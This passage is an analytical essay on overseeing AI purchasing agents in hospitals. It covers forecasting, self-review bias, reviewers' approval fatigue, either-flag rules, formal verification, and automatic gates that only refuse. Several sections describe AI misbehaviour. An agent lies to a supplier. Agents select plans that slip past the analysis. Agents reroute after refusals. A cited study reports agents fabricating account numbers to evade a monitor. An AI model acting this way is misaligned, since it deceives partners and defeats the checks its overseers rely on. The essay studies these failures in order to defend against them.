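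### Forecasts for the branches of a fault tree

AI has done far better at forecasting than these ratings suggest. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points a year earlier. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

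The tests differ in what counts as a right answer. Nair, Wu and their colleagues compared the models' answers with experts' opinions, but experts often disagree, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been better judgments. Forecasts are checked against what later happens, so the forecasting results are stronger evidence about probability estimates, at least for the kinds of events in the contests.

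Those events are fairly ordinary, such as how many cars a company delivers in a quarter. On its market questions, ForecastBench also gives forecasters a useful hint, the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that by August 2026 no forecaster with enough results to test had reliably beaten that price. Forecasters would not have this hint when predicting whether 12 hospitals will run out of an antibiotic, because nobody runs a prediction market on that.

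AI forecasts are therefore more useful for the basic events in a fault tree than for the top event. "Will Supplier A miss its deliveries for more than a week before next December?" is like a contest question, and after a few dozen such questions the hospitals would know whether to trust the forecasts. They could never check a claim that all 12 hospitals will run out once in 2,000 years. If an AI forecasts the basic events, the analyst can calculate the top event and see which forecasts the answer depends on. The analyst must still find the factory that both suppliers use, because accurate forecasts for each supplier do not show that the two will fail together.

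### A planner that checks its own plan

The simplest way to save time is to have the purchasing agent write the hazard analysis of its own plan. It already has the plan and could finish the analysis in minutes.

The research group Epoch AI gives AI models the work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. None of the tasks was a hazard analysis of the model's own plan, but a model with the same preference would probably find too few faults in a plan it had written.

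Wu and colleagues used a Qwen model to grade answers by other Qwen models, so they checked for a related bias. The model's grades agreed with experts' ratings about as well as GPT-5.5's grades did. That is mildly reassuring, but the grader could compare each description with an expert's answer, and a planner has no such answer. The check also relied on correlations, which would not show whether the grader added the same bonus to every Qwen answer.

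Even an unbiased planner would have the same gaps in its knowledge when it analysed its own plan. Suppose it overlooks a serious harm in one plan out of ten, and a separate analyst would overlook such a harm one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the harm in one plan out of 100. If the planner does both jobs with the same information, the shared model is a common cause of error in both. It will miss the harm again nearly every time, so the figure stays close to one in ten.

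Hiring a second AI helps only if it does not share the planner's sources of error:

| What the planner and analyst share | How both could miss the same harm | What the hospitals could do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Both lack the same knowledge or make the same mistake in reasoning | Use a model from another developer |
| The information | The planner's summary says there are two sources of the drug, and both believe it | Give the analyst direct access to supplier and ward records |
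| The goal | Both look for savings and treat hazards as obstacles | Ask the analyst only for ways to reach the listed losses |
| Control of the report | The planner edits or discards an unfavourable analysis | Send the analysis straight to the reviewer |

The information given to the model matters as much as the choice of model. If a very capable model reads only the plan, its analysis can cover the savings and the nurses, but not the clinic that buys from the same wholesaler. The planner should also have no influence over which model analyses the plan. Otherwise, it could try several and keep the one that raised the fewest objections, which is a milder version of choosing plans because they pass the analysis.

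Models from different developers may still miss the same hazards, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. The hospitals could test for this by hiding known hazards in old plans and recording which ones each model misses. If both models miss one hazard in ten but never the same one, the second model catches everything the first misses. If they miss the same ones, the second model adds only expense and a false sense of security. People should supply some of the hidden hazards from real incidents, since a model asked to invent them may produce the kind that models find easily.

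In answer to the question their title raises, Tetteh and colleagues say that the tool analyses itself and ordinary software checks the result. The software does not depend on the model to check whether a slot is empty or a report has unresolved errors. But it cannot check whether the model's account of the hospital is accurate, so someone or something else has to judge that.

### Plans that people cannot fully follow

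An independent analyst helps less if no one can follow the plan or the analysis. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes 4,000 orders for 300 drugs, timed using forecasts that the staff cannot reproduce. A pharmacist can read any single order but cannot tell why it should arrive on Tuesday, or how a Thursday delivery would affect the other orders.

Austin Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, argues that with advanced AI the difficulty starts before anyone reads a plan. Engineers often present their evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Long points out that this argument depends on how the engineers first draw the system boundary and specify the conditions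 under which they will argue that the system is safe.

Long argues that it is not clear how to apply these methods to a highly capable AI, or whether they work at all, because anyone who tries runs into unsolved scientific problems. These are the problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is and how it can reason about a world that contains it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of that field, describes an agent as a physical system whose parts can change and work against one another.

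The purchasing agent shows how this could become a practical problem. A car's brakes stay inside the car, but a more capable agent that can write software might set up a second program to place orders at night, or persuade a pharmacist to keep a private stock. The analyst would then have to decide whether the program and the pharmacist belong to the system. The conditions are also hard to specify, because the agent's own orders change prices and what wholesalers keep in stock. If it can also invent plans that no person has considered, nobody can list in advance the situations those plans will create.

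One could reply that engineers never have a perfect boundary, and that an incomplete analysis can still find real hazards. For example, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* to study a generic AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. They had only public documents, so they drew the boundary around the company and recorded each gap in the information.

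Carlucci and colleagues still found weaknesses. The public documents described someone with authority to expand the use of an AI system before an audit, but nobody with authority to cut it back. The documents also mentioned a power to pause the AI without naming who held it. The researchers acknowledge that real companies may well have such people and not disclose them. Either way, an outsider learns what to ask without a theory of how the AI reasons.

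This reply answers only part of Long's objection. Carlucci and colleagues found weaknesses in the arrangements around the AI, which people can describe, whereas Long's problems concern the AI itself. The boundary around the company also left out losses to the rest of society. Carlucci and colleagues say other analysts would probably have found a different set of hazards.

Long's argument weakens a safety case more than it weakens a search for hazards. A safety case has to show that nothing important is missing, which requires a sound boundary. A search can succeed by finding one way a patient could be killed, and that finding holds even if the boundary was wrong. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* likewise doubts that anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed for formal proof, but supports research into safeguards.

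A partial analysis of a plan that nobody fully understands can therefore justify rejecting or changing the plan, but finding no hazards is a much weaker reason to approve it. The hospitals can still check the 4,000 orders against limits they understand, such as three days of stock in every storeroom and a maximum share of each supplier's output. Those limits work whatever the agent's reasons are, but they cover only the hazards that someone has already found. To address other hazards, the staff could ask for a simpler plan that they and an independent analyst can trace, though it may save less money.

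## Giving the results to a person who can veto the plan

An analysis doesn't prevent harm if the reviewer reads it and approves the plan anyway. Whether the reviewer does this depends partly on which decisions the hospitals send to a person, what they show that person, and what they do when the analysis finds a hazard in a plan that seems fine.

### The calendar agent

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Aarya Doshi and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. The user enters an appointment at noon tomorrow for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment.

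The user could have vetoed the move, but the question was only about the meeting time. Nobody attacked the system, and each tool worked as intended. The leak was a side effect of a step the user had approved.

To prevent such leaks, Doshi and colleagues start in the same way as the hospitals did, by turning what people value into losses. They then turn the losses into requirements, and the requirements into rules precise enough for software to check:

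| Stage | The user | Other people at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Hearing about changes in time |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change comes late |
| Requirement | Emails give only the essential details of an event, unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly tells everyone attending about a change |
| Formal rule | No email contains anything its recipient is not entitled to see | One email to each person attending directly follows every change |

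The first rule treats the details of an event as private from anyone not attending it. Bob is attending the meeting but not the appointment, so the software would block any email that told him about the appointment. The software would not have to recognise that the appointment was sensitive, whereas a language model screening the emails would have to and might fail.

The rules sort the agent's actions into four tiers. The hospitals could do the same for their purchasing agents:

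| Tier | Calendar agent | Purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Sending private details to people not entitled to them | Ordering more than 80 packs a week while a shortage notice is in force |
| Required | Emailing everyone attending after a change | Alerting pharmacists when a storeroom falls below three days of stock |
| Allowed | Sending the first such email to each person without asking | Placing the usual weekly order |
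| Needs confirmation | Including private details that the user may want to share | Dropping a supplier or cutting the stock |

Software handles the first three tiers with automatic gates, which are rules for blocking or passing a plan without human review. A person has to decide only about the fourth tier, where a loss is possible but the action may still be worth taking.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a formal model, a description in logic of the agent, its tools and its messages. A program called the Alloy Analyzer tried every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. With the rules, the agent could still move a meeting and tell the attendees.

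This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave the agent able to do its job, but it isn't evidence about a working product. The team had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's actions, and no users took part. They left the question of whether people would tire of the confirmation requests for later.

The rules also depend on correct labels. If nobody has marked the appointment as private, the software will let it through. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label software tools from their descriptions, then simulated rules forbidding each kind of action. The system missed 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut this only to 11 percent, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The purchasing agents have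 few kinds of action, so the hospitals should have a person label each kind.

### What happens to people who approve all day

The fourth tier works only if people think before they confirm. Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of whether people think before they approve such requests, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

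The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and some of the decline may have come from hasty testers getting through more requests. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low for a command that was meant to look dangerous, and indirect harm is harder to see.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a slower change in the same direction among 400 people reviewing code written by AI agents for real projects. Across 11,429 reviews, they approved 27.9 percent of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while writing 22 percent fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The AI agents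 may have improved during the seven months of the study, which would justify some of the extra trust. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they think habit is the better explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

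Yan's main experiment suggests that asking for approval less often is not a sufficient remedy. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. Another first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The second group saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 percent for the first group.

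The people setting rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the requests came, they approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they saw. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, and an unrequested lounge pass is a minor harm, so the size of the difference may not carry over to hospitals. Still, the result is a warning about the confirmation tier. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when the person is busy, even though it feels cautious when they write the rule. If the hospitals already know they would never let an agent outbid a small clinic, they should block that action instead of choosing "ask".

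The wording of approval requests matters as well as their number. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), these requests tend to show a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, although the script could contain anything. The question about Bob's meeting also described an action without its effect.

People may also review a whole plan more carefully than a single step. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. The hospitals could therefore ask the reviewer once about the complete plan and have software stop any order that departs from the approved version.

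### Two ways to combine analysis and intuition

Suppose the reviewer has both an analysis of each plan and a feeling about it. The hospitals need a rule for when the two disagree, and an invented example shows why the rule matters.

The agents propose 10,000 plans, and 10 of them would do serious indirect harm. Intuition flags 10 percent of the harmful plans and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The analysis flags 90 percent of the harmful plans and 5 percent of the harmless ones. We assume the two checks are independent.

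Under an either-flag rule, one flag stops a plan. A harmful plan gets through only if both checks miss it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A harmless plan gets through with a probability of 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. Under a both-flags rule, the hospitals stop a plan only if the analysis finds a hazard and the plan feels wrong. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a harmful plan and 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 for a harmless one.

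| What stops a plan | Harmful plans stopped, out of 10 | Harmless plans stopped, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition alone | 1.0 | 200 |
| Analysis alone | 9.0 | 500 |
| Either flag | 9.1 | 689 |
| Both flags | 0.9 | 10 |

Under the both-flags rule, the hospitals would need an analysis of every plan, and the only benefit over intuition alone would be fewer false alarms. They would also stop slightly fewer harmful plans.

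Few organisations would deliberately tell a reviewer to act on a hazard table only when the plan also feels wrong, but they could easily get the same result by handing over the table and telling the reviewer to use their judgment. The veto would then still depend on intuition, and about nine-tenths of the analysis's value would be lost.

The result barely depends on the assumption of independence. If intuition catches only one harmful plan and the analysis also catches it, the either-flag rule stops 9 harmful plans and the both-flags rule stops 1. If intuition instead catches only the plan that the analysis misses, the either-flag rule stops all 10 and the both-flags rule stops none.

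Over 10,000 plans, the either-flag rule stops about 8 more harmful plans than the both-flags rule, but it also stops 679 more harmless ones, or about 83 false alarms for each extra harmful plan. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if the harm prevented is a patient's death and each false alarm only delays a plan by a day. They might not be during a shortage, when delaying an order can hurt patients too. The reviewer's workload at these hospitals would be modest. Twelve agents proposing one plan a week each would need 16 years to reach 10,000 plans, so the reviewer would face fewer than one false alarm a week.

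On these figures, adding intuition to the analysis has almost no benefit and produces 189 more false alarms. But the table counts only serious indirect harm, so it leaves out other wrongs that intuition catches, such as the agent's lie to its supplier. Whether the hospitals could do without the reviewer altogether is a separate question.

The hospitals could release a stopped plan once someone changes it, shows that the finding is mistaken, or gives a written reason for accepting the risk. "It seems fine to me" should not count as a reason, because accepting it would bring back the both-flags rule. A changed plan also needs a new analysis. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission, and the new route may lead to the same loss.

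### What the reviewer sees

An either-flag rule still leaves the reviewer free to override a finding, so the finding has to make the harm clear. It also has to counter people's tendency to discount harm that is indirect. The hospitals could present the orders that leave a small clinic without the antibiotic like this:

| Device | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give the chain in one sentence | "After a shortage notice, all 12 agents double their orders, the supplier runs out, and the clinic gets nothing." | One small trial with approval decisions |
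| Require a written reason for overriding | "I am approving this because the clinic has confirmed a month's stock." | A large trial with doctors, but failures elsewhere |
| Set a direct harm beside it | "The clinic's patients would be no worse off if our buyer had cancelled its order." | Experiments on moral judgment |
| Name the people harmed | "Patients at the clinic", not "disruption to other buyers" | Weak |
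| Fix the severity before showing the benefit | Two pharmacists rate the harm 9 out of 10 before they see the savings | No direct test |

**One sentence.** The trial is Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of its scenarios, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent has built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests of this general kind, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

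| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

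Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per display, the adjusted difference could be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The statement did not help when the violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the statement.

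The last result matters for hazard analysis because the chains are often long. Under the sentence, the hospitals should list each link in the chain on its own line, with the record that supports it. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar, partly because a confident summary can be wrong and a reviewer needs a way to check it.

No published trial seems to have compared reviewers with and without a formal hazard analysis. Hossain and colleagues come closest. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, gave 15 people structured material about the risks of code that AI had helped to write. The participants chose the right risk category in 37 of 38 cases with the material and in 15 of 37 without it. The difference is large, but it measures whether people understood the risk, and someone can understand a risk and still approve the plan.

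A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt surer of their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. The hospitals should therefore judge a new display by the plans reviewers stop when using it, and give little weight to whether reviewers like it.

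*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a prompt for a written reason that appeared when a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for an infection that usually does not need one. Other clinicians would see the reason in the patient's record. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" instead. The prompt went away if the clinician cancelled the prescription.

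That pilot was too small to show a reliable effect, but a larger trial tested the same kind of prompt in 47 primary care practices. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent of relevant visits in practices with the prompt, and from 24.1 to 13.1 percent in the comparison practices. The prompt accounted for about 7 percentage points of the fall.

Asking for reasons can also achieve nothing. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million warnings that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode. Staff gave no reason for 38 percent of them. They typed a reason in their own words for fewer than one in 200, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

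The two systems differed in many ways, so nobody can be certain why one worked. The successful prompt appeared only for certain diagnoses, and colleagues could read the answer. Almost anyone would stop writing reasons if there were millions of overridden warnings to explain. The purchasing agents would produce fewer than one flagged plan a week, few enough to ask for a proper reason each time. The hospitals should show the reasons to the pharmacists, and record a blank answer as "No reason was given for accepting this risk".

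The results can compare the plan's indirect harm with a direct act. In the drug-price experiments, Paharia and colleagues found that a side-by-side comparison removed people's leniency toward indirect harm. Nobody has tested whether the comparison changes vetoes. For the comparison to be fair, the direct act should have the same victims and the same likely injury.

Many charities rely on the idea that people care more about one identified victim than about a statistic. The evidence for this idea has weakened. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one attempt to replicate a well-known experiment on it. Maier and others made the attempt in 2024, and the entry records it as a failure. The hospitals would gain little by inventing a patient with a name and a photograph, and might mislead the reviewer. They should still say that the harm falls on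 patients at the clinic, because a reviewer cannot weigh a harm without knowing who suffers it.

Rating the severity of the harm before anyone sees the savings takes very little effort, so it is worth doing even without direct evidence that it helps. The same argument applies to writing the loss list in advance.

It also suggests an order for the review. The reviewer first reads the plan's steps, without the savings or the new nurses, and writes down anything that feels wrong. The reviewer then reads the findings and their severity, and finally the benefits. Writing down objections first also helps because a reviewer who has just read a clean analysis may stop looking for problems it does not cover.

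### Staying alert when most alarms are false

Under the either-flag rule, about one in 77 stopped plans would do serious indirect harm if carried out. The reviewer would see such a plan about once every 21 months, and might well have stopped expecting one by then.

Rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of targets when they search images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the share missed from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. Radiologists and airport screeners are affected too. Judging a plan is a different task from searching an image, and in some experiments rarity increased misses only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. A hospital reviewer may not learn that for months. The effect on plan reviews could therefore be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

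Because real weapons are rare, airports project false ones into the X-ray images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this principle with students who looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. The T appeared in only 10 percent of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 trials that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

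The hospitals could plant a plan with a known hazard about once a month and use software to make sure that no agent carries it out. They would need to vary the hazards, because a reviewer who has seen only planted shortages may become good at spotting shortages and still miss a leak of patient data. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had students look for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials.

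The hospitals can also use planted plans to learn how well the review is working, which they could otherwise learn only from real harm. If a reviewer approves two or three planted plans in a row, someone else should take over for a while.

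## Whether the analysis can replace the human veto

Replacing one tired reviewer with another may not help much. In the invented example of 10,000 plans, the reviewer's intuition added almost nothing to the hazard analysis. The hospitals could therefore use the analysis to block or approve plans automatically, with no human review. Any plan in which it found a serious hazard would be blocked, and the rest would be approved.

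### The case for an automatic gate

Human reviewers are slow, approve plans more readily the longer they do the job, and discount indirect harm. Software can run at any hour and applies the same rule however many plans it has checked, though people would still write the loss list.

Software can also check far more than it could a few years ago, provided someone can state the rule formally, meaning precisely enough for a computer to reason about. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input the proof covers, including inputs nobody has tried. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (ready-made code that other programs use).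 Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs.

Nobody has to read a formal proof line by line, because a small program called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, since the checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again. Kleppmann would rather have such a proof than have a person review AI-written code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify the core of a small operating system. The code has 6,657 lines and the proof about 1.6 million, which the researchers did not have to inspect.

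Such a proof would help most with plans that are too complicated for a person to follow. A pharmacist cannot trace the reasons for 4,000 orders, but an AI could prove that the ordering software never orders more than 80 packs a week while a shortage notice is in force, whatever forecasts it uses.

### From code to consequences

Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of computer. Within those limits, the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing their own built-in checks. Purchasing software with the same guarantee could still double every order.

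A proof is also only as good as the model and the specification (the formal statement of what the program should do) behind it. The operating-system team found 11 bugs in the system, but also one in the processor model their proof relied on. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a test set of 161 programming problems. In 80 of them, the specification used as the correct answer was arguably wrong, although the test set's builders had accepted it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the hard part is now deciding what to prove and how to model it. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the audit supports their claim.

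The same weakness affects checks on agents' plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, warns that a checker using a wrong rule can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan.

These mistakes occurred in descriptions of code and chips, which are much easier to describe exactly than a hospital. To prove that a plan will kill no patient, someone would have to express in mathematics how doctors choose a substitute drug, how wholesalers divide a scarce one, and how fast bacteria become resistant. The hospitals can prove that no agent orders more than 80 packs, but no proof about the software can show that this leaves enough for the small clinic, because that depends on what the supplier's other customers do. An automatic gate would therefore combine a few proofs with a hazard analysis that might be wrong.

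### Wrongs that are not on the list

An automatic gate would let the agent lie to its supplier, because the lie causes none of the listed losses. The hospitals could fix this by adding deception to the list. Software would then look for it in every plan, whereas a reviewer has to notice it afresh each time. This works for any kind of wrong that somebody has already spotted. But people often spot new kinds by reading plans, and with an automatic gate nobody reads them, so the list could stop growing just as the agents began to propose new kinds of plan.

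The hospitals could keep adding to the list by having staff read a sample of the plans that passed. Twelve agents that each propose one plan a week produce 624 a year. If one plan in 50 contains the same unlisted wrong and staff read one plan in ten, they will find it a little more than once a year. That is soon enough for a false promise to a supplier, but too late for anything serious. People therefore still need to read plans, though not every one before it goes ahead.

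### Deciding how much risk to accept

If both suppliers use the same factory, the agent's original plan raises the yearly risk that all 12 hospitals run out from 0.0045 to about 0.041, but it also pays for more nurses. No calculation can settle whether the nurses are worth the extra risk, because the answer depends on how much people value each outcome.

People can give part of the answer in advance by setting a limit, as aviation authorities do for failures that would bring down a plane. But the limit has to cover all the plans together. Suppose the gate passes any plan that adds less than one in 1,000 to the chance of a patient's death. If 624 plans a year each add almost that much, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is about 46 percent. A better rule would limit the total added risk for the year and subtract each plan's share from it. Software would track this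 total more reliably than a reviewer, who sees one plan at a time.

A yearly total is less useful when a plan reduces one loss but causes another. The new nurses might prevent some deaths while the smaller stock causes others, or causes postponed operations but no deaths. The hospitals cannot agree in advance on how to weigh every combination of losses the agents might propose. Plans like these should go to a person who can explain the choice to the people it affects.

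### Why a clean result proves less than a finding

People who read an analysis tend to overlook whatever the analysts left out, and nobody can prove that nothing is missing. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a version of this for computer programs. In the paper's setup, an AI writes programs that must never perform a certain operation, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

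If a program performs the forbidden operation at step 1,001, a record of its steps up to that point proves the violation, but a record of 1,001 steps without a violation does not rule one out at step 1,002. For example, a program might search the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. By the theorem, rules that never clear an unsafe program must also fail to clear some safe ones.

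This result applies to programs that could run forever. A list of 4,000 orders is finite, so software can check every order against a limit. If programs have a time limit, a gatekeeper can always judge them correctly, but in the worst case this takes about as long as running the program. Pérez-Acle also points out that the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Even a complete check would therefore cover only what somebody had thought to forbid.

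Supporters of replacement can fairly reply that reviewers cannot prove they have thought of everything either, and probably miss more. Incompleteness alone is therefore no reason to prefer a person, but it is a reason to trust the analysis more when it finds a hazard than when it finds none. An automatic gate can also repeat the same omission indefinitely. If the analysis leaves out small clinics, it may do so for all 624 plans in a year, while a new reviewer would at least have different blind spots.

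Requirements are easier to confirm if they call for something visible. Pérez-Acle recommends rules such as requiring a program to publish a signed statement before it acts. The hospitals could require an agent to obtain Supplier A's written confirmation of the full amount before it cancels Supplier B's contract. Software can check a short record to confirm that the agent did this, but it could never confirm in the same way that the agent will not leave a clinic without enough supplies.

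### Plans chosen because they pass

Pérez-Acle also tested gatekeepers on 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. A gatekeeper that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. Pérez-Acle then wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers. Each program computes the gatekeeper's decision about it and does the opposite. Seven gatekeepers that took shortcuts were wrong every time about the program written to defeat them. The only gatekeeper that was right ran the program for the whole time limit.

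A purchasing agent can cause a milder form of this problem without trying to defeat anyone. It only has to write many plans, discard those the gate blocks, and submit the one that saves the most money. Suppose it writes 1,000 plans, 100 of them harmful, and the analysis catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and never blocks a harmless one. That leaves 910 plans, 10 of them harmful, so an agent that chose one at random would choose a harmful plan 1.1 percent of the time.

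But the agent chooses the plan with the largest savings, and harmful plans may well save more, because an easy way to save money is to push costs onto someone else. Let the savings from harmless plans follow a bell curve, and let the savings from harmful plans follow the same curve, moved upward:

| How much more the average harmful plan saves | Chance that the best plan to pass is harmful |
|---|---|
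| No more | 1.1% |
| One standard deviation | About 16% |
| Two standard deviations | About 68% |

In the last row, the average harmful plan saves more than 98 percent of the harmless plans do. The analysis is as good as before and would still catch 90 percent of any harmful plans that the hospitals planted as a test. The test would therefore not reveal the problem, which is that the agent's choice favours the few harmful plans that the analysis misses.

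Agents may also keep trying after a refusal. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents carried out transactions under company rules. A monitor stopped up to 94 percent of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked them, they made up details such as account numbers to get past it. The study used two small models and nobody has repeated it, so Dantas and colleagues put the evidence in their lowest category. The behaviour is still a good reason to limit how many times an agent can revise and resubmit a plan.

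Returning the decision to a person would not solve the problem. An agent that submits whatever a reviewer is likely to approve will favour harms that the reviewer misses, and reviewers miss more of them. The hospitals would do better to change the search. In the example with a 68 percent risk, they could:

- **Improve the analysis.** If it catches 99 percent of harmful plans instead of 90, the risk falls to about 13 percent.
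- **Choose less greedily.** If software picks at random from the tenth of the passing plans with the largest savings, the risk falls to about 8 percent, at the cost of some savings.
- **Hold back a second analysis.** If a separate analyst examines only the chosen plan and independently catches 90 percent of harmful plans, the risk falls to about 7 percent.

The agent must never see the results of the second analysis, or it can start choosing plans to pass it too. The reviewer should also know how many plans the agent discarded, since a plan that passed on the 400th attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

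### A gate that can only refuse

Finding a hazard is better evidence that a plan is unsafe than finding none is that it is safe. The hospitals could therefore reject a plan automatically when the analysis finds a hazard, but require a person to approve any other plan. The reviewer could not override a rejection by giving a written reason for accepting the risk. The rejection would stand until someone changed the plan or corrected a factual mistake in the analysis.

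In the example of 10,000 plans, this gate would refuse 9 harmful plans and about 500 harmless ones. The reviewer would read the other 9,491 and have a one in ten chance of noticing the one harmful plan among them. The hospitals should therefore ask the reviewer to look for wrongs that are not on the list, and to decide whether any trade between losses is acceptable, instead of repeating the search for hazards.

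Even that is too much reading for routine plans. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can avoid classifying every plan by using a list that software can check. The list has to include every plan the gatekeeper must pass and none that it must refuse. The usual weekly order could go on such a list and be approved without human review. But simple lists become less useful as systems grow. In Pérez-Acle's tests on small model systems, the simplest rule passed 72 percent of the safe systems with three possible states but only 47 percent of those with up to five.

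Refusing a plan can also hurt people. If a mistake in the analysis causes the gate to block an urgent order, a storeroom may run out of supplies. Each refusal therefore needs a safe fallback, such as continuing the usual weekly order. The hospitals would also need a quick way to appeal to someone whose budget does not benefit from the plan. One of the 500 false refusals would occur about every 12 days, and if staff had no way to correct them, they would soon demand a weaker gate.

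### Loosening oversight as a record builds

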